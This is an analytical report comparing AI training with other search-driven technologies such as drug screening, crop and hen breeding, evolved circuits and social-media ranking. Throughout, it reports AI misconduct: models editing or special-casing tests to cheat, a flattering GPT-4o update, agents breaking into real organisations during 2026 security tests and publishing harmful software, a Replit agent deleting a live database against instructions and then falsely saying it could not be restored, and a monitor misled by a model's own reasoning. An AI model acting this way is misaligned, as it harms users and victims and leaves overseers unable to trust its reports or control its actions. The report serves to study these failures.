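| Telling the model to stop and report flawed tests | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1% on LiveCodeBench tasks | o3 fell only to 33% |
| Hiding the tests | Fell almost to zero | Models also solved fewer ordinary tasks |
| Making the tests read-only | Fell most for models that mainly edit tests | Special-casing and similar tricks still work |
| Letting the model end the task and ask for a human | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, and o3 from 49% to 12%, on SWE-bench tasks | Much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |

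The first result seems to conflict with METR's finding that instructions hardly help. A plausible explanation is that METR mostly told the model to avoid cheating, whereas Zhong and colleagues told it what to do instead. However, the tasks and models also differed.

Changing what the model learns is harder. Developers could use a monitor to detect cheating during training and penalize the model for it. METR warns that this would also favor any cheating the monitor misses, as happened with Ofria's filter for digital organisms. In *ImpossibleBench*, monitors based on language models caught 86% to 89% of cheating on the simpler tasks but only 42% to 65% on the complex ones, so much of the cheating would escape the penalty and could be reinforced. METR prefers to use the monitor's findings to repair the scoring code.

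In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that a shortcut is acceptable, so that using it no longer means disobeying instructions. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy that can still have undesirable effects on other tasks.

Developers can also reward good habits directly. OpenAI trained a model on realistic scenarios, rewarding traits such as truthfulness, and the model did better on several alignment tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B with about 51,000 attempts. The benefits extended to subjects outside the training data and persisted when prompts tried to give the model a harmful persona. Results on other models were much weaker, which Samyani and Jozdien attribute to the quality of their data and to newer models having less room to improve. Transfer between tasks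 can evidently spread good habits as well as bad ones, an advantage that makers of evolved circuits don't have.

### From laboratory rates to harm in use

Laboratory tests measure only how often a model cheats, but the amount of harm also depends on other quantities. Suppose that one real programming task in 200 comes with a faulty test, and that a model cheats on 54% of those, the rate measured in the laboratory. It would then cheat on about one task in 370. Whether this harmed anyone would depend on how often reviewers missed the fault and on what the program did.

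METR considered the cheating it saw relatively benign because o3 described its tricks openly and the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways. But METR was looking for cheating, and a busy customer who wasn't might miss it.

Models can also behave differently because they recognize a test. Some of the models that Højmark and colleagues examined sided with users because they reasoned that an evaluator would want them to. Such a model may be less safe elsewhere than it looks in the laboratory. A test could also make a model look less safe than it is. METR notes that a model might treat an artificial task as a game in which clever loopholes are part of the challenge.

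## Incident reports from AI systems in use

When an AI system in use goes wrong, outsiders learn about it only if somebody notices the problem and the company, a victim or a journalist publishes an account. In a laboratory, researchers decide what to measure before a model starts work.

### A chatbot trained on its users' approval

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model flatter users. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the flattery to giving short-term feedback too much weight. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how this happened.

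OpenAI trains its models against several reward signals, which measure such things as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Other changes affected how the model used memory and recent information. The new version validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI calls this explanation an early assessment, and neither account describes an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up signal.

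Before the release, OpenAI's standard behavior tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but no test measured flattery, and OpenAI went ahead because the users had liked it. The user trial was poorly suited to detecting flattery because it relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which mostly measured the same approval that training had just rewarded.

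OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce its flattery. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, compared with the five years that rofecoxib was on sale.

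The update still reached very many people in five days, because 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If it had seriously harmed, say, one user in 100,000, that would have been up to 5,000 people. A trial with 100,000 users would probably have included only one or two of them, and they might well have pressed thumbs-up.

The case supports one part of the hypothesis about AI. The search used live reactions from users and apparently found a weakness in how they judge answers. A chatbot trained only on old text would not have had that signal. The case also shows corrective feedback working well, since users recognized the flattery and complained.

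### Models that broke out of security tests

AI agents, which carry out tasks by running programs and using websites, can do damage without persuading anybody. In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google entered real organizations' computer systems during hacking tests built by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. Each model had to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of information. The network should have been sealed off, but a misconfiguration left it connected to the internet. In one scenario, the fictional company's name also matched a real web domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the match to human error and reports that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations.

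These tests used models without their usual safeguards, so they are weak evidence of how often customers would see such behavior. But the intrusions were real and nobody intended them, so they were accidents in the broad sense.

The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real systems, but not what they did there. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. The test instructions had said there was no internet access, so the models could arguably have mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic revised this view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which faulted the models for recklessness and for biased reasoning, meaning that they explained away evidence that the systems were real.

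| Model | Conduct after reaching the internet | Whether it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognized that its target was a real company and assumed that the company was part of the exercise | No |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software in a public repository while describing its surroundings as simulated | No |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Checked whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a copy, and broke into an unrelated organization | Yes, once it realized its mistake |
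| Google's Gemini | Entered three companies' systems | Yes, according to Google, once it recognized them as real |
| Meta's Muse Spark | Entered another company's system | Not stated |

In a fourth Anthropic case, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. In *ImpossibleBench*, giving models a way to end an impossible task greatly reduced cheating in some of them, so a working way to abort might have helped here too.

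Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 case the most serious. The harmful software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. To find out whether the model acted this way because it mistakenly believed it was in a simulation, researchers restarted it from various points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, which saw each piece of evidence without the preceding work, were much more likely to identify it as real. Working on the task therefore seems to have contributed to the model's belief that it was in a simulation.

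Google took a milder view of its own case. According to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026), a Google vice president said that "the model acted appropriately", because it retrieved no information from the three companies. That conclusion rests on only three cases. Anthropic's research model also stopped by itself, but it continued the attack in most reruns. If Gemini's three cases were independent, stopping in all three would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with continuing up to 63% of the time.

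Anthropic found no single cause in training. One of its suggestions, which bears directly on the hypothesis, is that a model may learn to assume a simulation whenever it is unsure, because many training tasks use simulated websites and programs. In about 0.025% of its reinforcement-learning episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that its surroundings were simulated. If this contributed to the accident, the problem was feedback that was too artificial, and more realistic training might have reduced it.

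Habits of reward hacking may matter more. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of another 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a security benchmark. None of eight ordinary Claude models attacked the simulated platform, but a version researchers had trained to reward-hack attacked it in 38% of runs. This adds to the evidence that cheating learned in training can carry over to new situations.

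In the real Hugging Face incident, unlike the others, nobody had left the internet connection open. OpenAI's agent got online through a previously unknown software flaw, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a log of these cases, infers from OpenAI's timeline that the model was still in training. If so, the training process itself caused the accident, before there was a finished product. Feldt's braking programs, by contrast, evolved in a simulator with no connection to a plane.

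### An agent with access to live data

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company that sells programming tools. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then wrongly said that the data could not be restored. Lemkin recovered it with Replit's rollback function. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized publicly and announced that the company would keep development databases separate from live ones.

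Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts. The posts include the agent's explanation that it had "panicked", which is poor evidence of what went on inside the model. Training may help explain why the agent ignored an instruction. But the deletion mattered only because Replit's product let the agent write directly to live data, a permission that careful companies often deny their human programmers.

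An incident at Meta had a similar mixture of causes. Bonifield (2026) reports that an engineer asked an internal agent to analyze a colleague's technical question, and that the agent also posted its own reply on the company forum. The reply's inaccurate advice led to employees having unauthorized access to company and user data for almost two hours. Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data.

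### Driverless cars and the value of a denominator

These reports don't show how often such accidents happen per task. Driverless cars are the main exception, because one company, Waymo, publishes the distance its cars travel. Waymo's driving software relies heavily on trained neural networks, so its cars are partly a product of search, but engineers chose the sensors, maps and safety checks around those networks.

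The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organization funded by insurers, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 driverless crashes serious enough that a typical person would report them to the police, over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That is about 1.3 per million miles, 68% below the human rate, which implies a human rate of about 4. Crashes that injured someone were 81% less common per mile. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

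The raw reports that companies sent regulators would have given a very different impression. They included hundreds of duplicates, as well as cases in which the automation was off or no real crash had occurred. After the researchers removed these, 736 crashes remained, of which only 22% were serious enough for a fair comparison. Until 2025, scraping the underside of a car on the way into a parking lot counted as a crash. Human drivers, by contrast, fail to report about half of their crashes. Cruise, a competitor, had 50 of the serious crashes, but without its mileage nobody can tell whether its crash rate was high or low.

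Waymo's newer figures cover about 220 million driverless miles up to March 2026. By the company's analysis, its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo puts the difference at 47 crashes, while EVwire, a trade newsletter, puts it at 45. Either number implies about three such crashes for Waymo's cars and about 50 for human drivers. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 80% to 99%. Deaths are too rare for a useful comparison, since human drivers would have had only two or three fatalities over this distance at the US average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles.

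The comparison also calls for caution because the average for human drivers includes people who are drunk or half asleep, and a sober, attentive driver is harder to beat. Waymo also chooses where its cars operate, and other companies' cars may be less safe. Still, the independent study and the company's analysis both found a large improvement, and neither chance nor generous assumptions can easily explain all of it.

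Waymo's safety record counts against any version of the hypothesis in which a large search and real-world feedback are enough to make a technology dangerous. Waymo has plenty of both, and its cars appear safer than the drivers they replace. It also gets unusually good corrective feedback, because crashes are hard to overlook and the law requires companies to report them, and because Waymo expanded one city at a time, much like the phases of a drug trial, from Phoenix in 2020 to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024.

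### What incident databases count

The public AI Incident Database has gathered reports of harm and near misses since 2020, mostly from the news. The OECD runs a similar monitor that separates incidents, in which harm occurred, from hazards, in which it plausibly could have. These collections show that certain kinds of failure happen in use, and engineers can search them for precedents before releasing a similar system, much as a single doctor's case report can alert others to a drug reaction.

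Incident reports alone cannot show that AI is becoming more dangerous, though they are often used that way. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. Over roughly the same period, the number of people using ChatGPT each week tripled, from 100 million to 300 million. Incidents per user may therefore have fallen, or they may have risen if people were using AI for riskier work or if journalists had lost interest in minor failures.

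The number of incidents depends on who is counting. The OECD's monitor has two entries dated August 6, 2026, for what appears to be the same intrusion by Meta's model. *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports no damage, while *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) describes altered systems and harm to property. Irregular argues that the cases its customers disclosed after July 30 all stem from the same underlying issue and are not materially separate. One faulty test scenario could reasonably count as one incident, one per AI developer, or one per organization that a model entered.

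Incident reports can also label similar flaws differently. OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerabilities Exposed Users to Data Theft Risks* (2025) classes flaws that security researchers found, and Google patched, as harm that had already occurred. OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025) classes a comparable flaw as only a hazard, because the news article reported no breach.

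Companies that search for incidents and disclose them can also look worse than companies that don't. Anthropic found its fourth case because it kept searching after its first announcement, scanning about 481 million records in all. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google learned of the Gemini intrusions at the end of July and saw no need to disclose them publicly. Google confirmed them in September, after a newspaper asked. Many database entries also concern deliberate misuse, such as scams that imitate a relative's voice, and researchers must remove these before studying accidents.

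An incident rate is useful only if its denominator counts real opportunities for harm. Anthropic's first review found intrusions in 6 of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. The UK's AI Security Institute found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 runs of two of its own tests, according to a report quoted by Willison. The second rate is more than 3,000 times the first, but the Institute had deliberately given its agents internet access, while Anthropic's figure includes every run in which a model could have obtained it. The Institute also included unsuccessful attempts, whereas Anthropic counted only actual break-ins.

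### Which faults people find after release

Nearly all of these faults were easy to stop once people knew about them. How soon people found out varied enormously.

| Case | How people found out | Time until discovery | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | Users' reactions and early monitoring | About three days | Previous version restored about two days later |
| Claude in security tests | A search of old records, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Up to about seven months | Anthropic stopped all such tests on the day it found the first signs |
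| Gemini in security tests | Google received a report | About two months | Irregular fixed the test environment |

The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. Other cases became known only because outsiders looked for them. In September, independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had spent weeks leaving one another thousands of messages on public wikis. The Wikimedia Foundation then checked its own sites and found activity by such agents dating back to May.

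Automatic monitoring can shorten these delays, but a model's own account of its work can mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, itself a language model, on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the written reasoning in the record led it to classify the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, it flagged about half. The other monitors Anthropic tried did better, including a new one that can block actions as they happen.

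Slow harm to users is harder to detect than an intrusion, which leaves a record. OpenAI removed the most obvious flattery within days, but journalists have described people whose delusions ChatGPT reinforced, in some cases before the April update. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, written in response to one such article, compares OpenAI's statements with its actions. These reports don't show how many people were harmed, or whether the chatbot caused their troubles or only made them worse. OpenAI acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, so even a thorough test from 2024 might have missed the use that mattered most.

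Finding such harm requires a comparison group, as it does for drug reactions that resemble common illnesses. A chatbot company could keep some users on an older version for several months and compare how they fare with how users of the new version do, but it would need to measure something other than approval. After the April episode, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but that measure could miss the harm, because a person who has come to depend on a flattering chatbot may stay satisfied with it for a long time.

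## The technologies side by side, and others in the same corner

The table compares the five kinds of technology on the two axes of the hypothesis. It also shows how long faults stayed hidden and the worst unintended harm on record.

| Technology | Amount of search | What each test measures | Match between test and use | Delay before people find a fault | Worst recorded harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
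| Genetic algorithms in simulators | About 30,000 candidates in a typical run | Performance in a simplified world | Poor wherever the simulator is wrong | Usually short, once someone examines the winner | A false claim about faster code, later retracted |
| Circuits evolved on chips | 250,000 tests | Output of one chip over a few seconds | Exact for that chip and room, worse elsewhere | Minutes, once conditions change | None |
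| Drugs | Up to 500,000 compounds in the laboratory, billions by computer | At first action on one protein, at the end patients' health | Poor for early screens, good for large trials | Typically 4.2 years after approval | More than 10,000 babies with birth defects from thalidomide |
| Trading strategies | 8,800 rules in one published search, up to millions at firms | Simulated profit on past prices | Fair in calm markets, poor in a crisis | Seconds to days | Losses of 5% to 30% at some funds in August 2007 |
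| Trained AI systems | 1.6 to 6.4 million graded attempts, after pre-training on trillions of tokens | Prediction of text, success on artificial tasks, approval by raters and users | Good for mathematics, mixed for programming, poor for slow effects on users | Three days to seven months in known cases | One death in the 2018 Uber crash, and break-ins at several organizations |

Some of these entries are much more reliable than others. The counts for circuits and for the 8,800 trading rules each come from a single experiment, so they are exact but may not be typical. The AI count is an estimate from a published training recipe. The 4.2-year delay for drugs comes from a study of every new drug the FDA approved over a decade, whereas the delays for AI come from a handful of cases that happened to become public. The column on the match between test and use is a judgment, because nobody has measured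 that match on a common scale.

The harms listed in the table have mixed causes. People's decisions contributed to the thalidomide disaster and the Uber crash, and search was at most an indirect cause of the 2007 losses. Drugs have also had more time to cause harm, because they have been in mass use for many decades and chatbots for only a few years.

### How the ranking depends on the unit

AI has the largest search by some counts but not by others. The table below ranks one example from each field, and several of its figures rest on rough assumptions.

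| Unit | Order, from the largest search to the smallest |
|---|---|
| Candidates tested | Drugs by computer (billions), AI (millions), circuits (250,000), genetic algorithms (30,000), trading (8,800) |
| Most bits of selection possible | AI (6.5 trillion), circuits (1,800), genetic algorithms (1,600), drugs (36), trading (13) |
| Computation spent on testing, in operations | AI (10^25), drugs by computer (10^19), genetic algorithms (10^10), trading (10^8), circuits (almost none) |

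Converting the number of candidates into bits with log₂ N narrows the gaps but cannot change the order. The second row uses the more general measure, which is how improbable the result was before the search began. For a screen of 70 billion compounds, both measures give a ceiling of 36 bits. Thompson's circuit has a ceiling of 1,800 bits, the number needed to configure it. A simulated robot's gait described by 50 numbers of 32 bits each has a ceiling of 1,600 bits. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion adjustable numbers of 16 bits each, so its ceiling is about 6.5 trillion bits. The true amount of selection could be far below these ceilings, because many different settings may work equally well.

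Among the computation figures, only the one for AI comes from a developer. The drug figure assumes a screen of a billion molecules, each taking one second to check on a processor that performs ten billion operations a second. The genetic algorithm figure assumes a million operations per simulated test, and the trading figure assumes ten operations per daily price. Thompson's search used almost no computation because it tested circuits by running them on the chip itself.

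Computation therefore measures the resources a search uses more than the selection it achieves. A wasteful search also scores higher on it than an efficient one that reaches the same result. Improbability comes closest to measuring what matters for accidents, which is how far a search can get from anything people would have expected, but nobody knows how to calculate it for a whole trained network. AI leads in computation by so much that errors in the assumptions hardly matter. It plausibly leads in selection too, but nobody has measured that.

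### Crops and livestock

Breeders were running searches with real-world feedback long before computers. The National Research Council's *Safety of Genetically Engineered Foods* (2004) reports that plant breeders often start with about 2,000 sister lines from one cross and spend several years reducing them to a single new variety. Choosing one line from 2,000 amounts to about 11 bits of selection, and breeders then use the winners as parents for the next search. They test the lines in real soil and weather, so breeding ranks high for feedback even though each round of search is small.

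The US corn blight of 1970 struck corn with a trait that breeders had chosen for convenience. To make hybrid seed, companies cross two inbred lines and must stop the female parent from pollinating itself. Workers used to do this by pulling off its tassels, which carry the pollen. Plants with Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, an inherited trait carried outside the cell nucleus, produce no working pollen, so companies could skip this step. Curry (2022), in *Hybrid Seeds in History and Historiography*, writes that the trait made seed cheaper to produce and had no other advantage. By 1970 an estimated 85% to 90% of US corn contained it, according to Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem*.

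The trait also made corn highly vulnerable to a new race of a fungus that had done little damage in the United States. Between February and late August 1970, the fungus spread from the southeastern states to Minnesota and Canada. The harvest fell about 700 million bushels, or 15%, below the forecast, though drought caused part of the shortfall. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, puts the loss at $1 billion in 1970 dollars.

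There had been warnings. According to Bruns, the new race was discovered in the Philippines in 1961. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (2025) describes an experiment in which inbred lines with the trait succumbed to a different blight, while otherwise identical lines without it resisted. AgWeb's *When the Corn Died* recounts that Art Hooker of the University of Illinois warned in the spring of 1970 that the many inbred lines in use shared a hidden weakness.

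*Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* disputes the textbook view that breeders made a grievous error, and attributes the epidemic to bad luck. The epidemic ended after one year partly because of good luck. Farmers planted more resistant seed in 1971, but Bauer considers the cool, dry summer the most important factor in holding the fungus back. Years of field trials had given breeders plenty of feedback about yield, but the trials could not reveal a weakness to a fungus that had not yet arrived.

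The toxin that made the Lenape potato harmful could also improve a plant's performance in tests. All potatoes make this toxin, solanine, which protects them from pests. In the 1960s, government and university researchers worked with a snack company to breed the Lenape, which made excellent potato chips. Koerth-Baker (2013), in *The case of the poison potato*, reports that some of the first people to eat it, mostly breeders and others in agriculture, suffered severe nausea. It left the market in 1970, three years after its development, according to a record in the US National Plant Germplasm System. Researchers later grew it alongside five other varieties at 39 sites. It contained nearly 30 milligrams of solanine per 100 grams, compared with about 8 in an average Russet potato, because of its genes rather than the growing conditions.

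According to the National Research Council, breeders keep lines that resist insects and disease, and may not learn that a toxin is responsible until somebody falls ill. Celery breeders have made the same mistake with chemicals that deter insects but can give workers who handle the plants severe skin reactions in sunlight. In both crops, the hidden harm rose with the qualities breeders were selecting for, but breeders who know about the toxin can reverse this by measuring it and rejecting the worst lines. Breeders have since used the Lenape potato as a parent of successful varieties, keeping the genes that make it good for chips and discarding those for high solanine.

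It is hard to tell from crops whether larger searches cause more surprises. Genetic engineers start with fewer lines, about 30 for the papaya and flax varieties that the National Research Council describes, but regulators examine their crops more closely. Breeders who use radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations have produced more than 2,200 varieties, and the Council found no case in which an unexpected effect forced one off the market. However, new conventionally bred varieties, including these, rarely undergo safety tests.

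### The hens that killed their cage mates

An experiment on laying hens comes closer to isolating a cause. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) describes how William Muir housed hens from a commercial line in family groups, with untrimmed beaks, and bred from the families that did best as groups. In five generations, annual mortality fell from 68% to 8.8%, and eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237.

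Meanwhile, the company that owned the commercial line had kept selecting hens for individual output in single-bird cages. About 20 years after taking the first sample, the researchers took another and put the lines in cages of 12. By 58 weeks of age, 89% of the newer commercial hens had died, compared with 54% of an unselected line from the original stock and 20% of Muir's. Kept alone, the commercial hens laid more eggs than either of the other lines. Farmers trim hens' beaks and dim the lights to limit pecking, so they would see lower death rates than these.

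Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*, give the mathematics. Let D be the effect of a hen's genes on her own performance, and S their effect on each of her cage mates. In a cage of n birds, her genes contribute

total effect = D + (n − 1)S

If breeders select on D alone, the average performance of birds in such cages changes in proportion to

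Var(D) + (n − 1) × Cov(D, S)

Var is the variance, and the covariance is negative if hens that do well tend to harm their neighbors. Suppose the variance is 1 and the covariance is −0.1. For hens kept in pairs, the expression equals 0.9, so selection improves the flock. For cages of 12, it equals −0.1, so the same selection makes the flock worse. The example assumes that a hen does as much harm to each neighbor in a large group as in a small one, which Ellen and colleagues consider unlikely for most traits.

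Similar reversals have occurred in other animals. When researchers selected individual flour beetles to increase population size, the next generation's population was smaller. In quail, selecting the heaviest birds achieved nothing when cage mates were unrelated, but it worked when they were relatives, because a bird that harmed its neighbors was then also harming birds that shared its genes. However, selecting whole families increases inbreeding.

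Both searches for better hens used living birds and real eggs. Muir's test also included the other birds a hen would live with, and it produced the safer hens. The commercial line went through a longer search, but a longer search for group performance would presumably not have made the hens more violent.

### Natural selection

Natural selection tests far more variants than any breeder can, and all its feedback comes from real conditions. Suppose an infection contains a billion bacteria, and one in 100 million has a mutation that protects it from an antibiotic. About ten bacteria survive the treatment, and their descendants can restart the infection. If a doctor gives two drugs that work in different ways, a bacterium needs a separate mutation for each drug to survive. If the second mutation is as rare as the first, only about one bacterium in ten quadrillion would have both by chance, so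 the infection almost certainly contains none. This is one reason doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once.

Drug-resistant bacteria directly caused an estimated 1.27 million deaths in 2019. A large search with real feedback can therefore do enormous harm even when the candidates have no intelligence. But bacteria are not a technology, and nobody chose an objective for them, so they are not an example of an imperfect proxy going wrong.

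Natural selection can also produce organisms that exploit the products of human search. *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens* compares the corn blight with Victoria blight, an epidemic in oats. In each case, a fungus evolved to attack plants through a trait that breeders had introduced less than 30 years earlier.

Some writers treat evolution as a model for AI training. Natural selection favored people who left many descendants, yet people now use contraception. By analogy, developers who train an AI system towards one goal may get a system that pursues another. A related fear is a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly leap ahead, as human abilities did with civilization, and the methods that kept it well behaved stop working.

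Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that evolution and AI training are too different for this comparison. Animals learn over billions of steps during their lives, but they lose what they learned when they die, and selection only slightly changes the mix of traits in the next generation. Human abilities grew explosively once people could pass on large amounts of knowledge through culture. AI training has no such bottleneck to remove, because each step changes the system that does the learning and the next step builds on the result.

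Quintin Pope has also objected to the argument about goals. He argues that evolution shapes the genome, which sets up a brain's ability to learn, whereas training directly shapes what an AI system has learned. Ancient and modern people are also different learners with different experiences, so differences between them are poor evidence of how one trained system will behave in new surroundings. People like ice cream because eating it activates their brains' reward circuits. Pope concludes that AI developers should not reward bad actions, though he concedes that this is not easy.

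In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Pope sets an unreasonable standard. He argues that if people had to ignore every precedent whose mechanism they understood and that did not apply directly to AI, they would have to reject nearly all arguments from comparable cases. Pope replies with the example of an imaginary carmaker, Evo-Inc, that fits landmines as hubcaps. He argues that Evo-Inc's disasters are no evidence about other carmakers if their decisions have completely different causes.

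Mowshowitz is right that an analogy can be useful even when some of the causes differ, but Pope has identified a difference that matters for predicting sudden leaps. Pope's account of animals is slightly oversimplified, since many songbirds learn their songs from older birds. For reward hacking, the dispute matters less now that researchers can study the behavior directly in trained models. Those studies also show that Pope's advice is hard to follow, because a grader that doesn't detect cheating will reward it.

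### Feeds tuned on live users

Social media companies rank posts with systems that predict how each user will react and learn from billions of real reactions. These systems get far more live feedback than a typical language model.

In January 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favor "meaningful social interactions", giving extra weight to comments and shares. The company said it wanted people to spend less time scrolling passively and more time in contact with friends and family. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported, from leaked internal documents, that Facebook's researchers had found the change rewarded outrage. It also reported that European political parties had told the company they were posting more negative material as a result. Facebook replied that political divisions had been growing for decades before it existed. The documents are good evidence that the company saw a problem,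 but they do not show how much anger the change added.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, measured the effect of ranking more directly. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected, for each, the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Each participant then rated both sets, with the tweets in random order, so their choice of whom to follow could not explain differences between the sets.

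| Outcome | Effect of Twitter's ranking, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

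Twitter's own experiments had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the site. For political tweets, the ranking therefore raised its proxy while showing people ones they said they wanted less. The researchers also re-ranked the tweets by what each participant said they wanted. This reduced anger, but mostly by removing tweets from the other political side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same.

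These are small to moderate effects on immediate reactions. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study captured only one moment. A separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of ranking on political hostility after two weeks to three months. But neither study could detect a slower change, in which people learn what the algorithm rewards and write angrier posts.

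### Is AI alone in the corner?

Unless "AI" is defined broadly, it is not the only technology in the corner with a large search and rich real-world feedback. Natural selection is a search that belongs there too, though it is not a technology, and breeding comes close. Ranking systems are the strongest candidates, but most large ones now use trained neural networks. If "AI" means general-purpose models such as chatbots, ranking systems are a separate technology in the same corner, and the hypothesis that AI is alone there is wrong. If it means anything trained on large amounts of data, ranking systems count as AI, but so would almost any other technology with a large search and rich feedback, which makes the hypothesis true mostly by definition.

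It is also uncertain whether AI belongs in this corner, because most language-model training involves less contact with the world than a field trial of corn does. Driverless cars and chatbots trained on users' ratings fit better.

Harm in the five fields shows no reliable trend towards the corner. One rough order, from most to least harm, is drugs, AI, trading, genetic algorithms and circuits. The rank correlation between this order and the number of candidates tested is 0.6, where 1 means two orders agree completely and −1 means one reverses the other. Counting a million trading strategies instead of 8,800 raises it to 0.9, and using the ceiling on bits of selection lowers it to −0.2. With only five fields, a correlation of at least 0.9 in either direction would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The fields also differ in many other ways, including how many people they affect.

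A further problem is that harm can lead to richer feedback. The United States tightened its rules for testing drugs after thalidomide, while tone detectors face no similar rules because they are unlikely to injure anyone. Dangerous technologies would therefore tend to have richer tests even if every test made them safer.

Comparisons within a single field avoid some of these difficulties, and they show that added feedback can make results safer or worse. Testing hens in groups and circuits on several chips made the results safer because the added feedback included the conditions that caused the failures. Feedback from live users made things worse on Twitter and apparently in ChatGPT's April 2025 update. It measured what people clicked on or approved of at the time, which rewarded anger and flattery.

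## Differences that the two axes leave out

A large search and rich feedback may make surprising behavior more likely, but the harm depends on what the system can do. Thompson's tone detector surprised people without hurting anyone, so it is a useful test for other proposed differences between AI and older technologies. One can imagine adding each difference to the circuit and ask whether the circuit would then have been dangerous.

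### Range of actions

The tone detector had one output wire, meant to carry either 0 or 5 volts. Over the ten bursts of tone in a test, it could give 1,024 different sequences of answers, few enough for a person to list. An AI agent that has 20 tools and takes ten steps can use the tools in about ten trillion different sequences, not counting the different inputs it could give them. Nobody can check them all, so a fault may cause a kind of harm that nobody thought to guard against.

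The stakes of a system's use matter separately from its range of outputs. If an engineer had connected the tone detector to a train's brakes, its brief errors at 43°C could have killed people, even though it had only two outputs. A hand-designed circuit with the same errors would have been just as dangerous.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) says that AI systems did harm only through the power people put directly in their control. This is no longer safe to assume, because in 2026 several models under test broke into systems that nobody had meant them to reach.

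Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people can still limit this power. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that AI will keep getting more capable, but argue that it need not become more powerful as a result. Under the security principle of "least privilege", for example, a program gets access only to what its task requires. Engineers can also make actions reversible and have a system fall back to a safe state when it malfunctions. Narayanan and Kapoor don't recommend that a person approve every action, because the reviewer tends to approve actions without checking them, or the company loses business to a less careful competitor.

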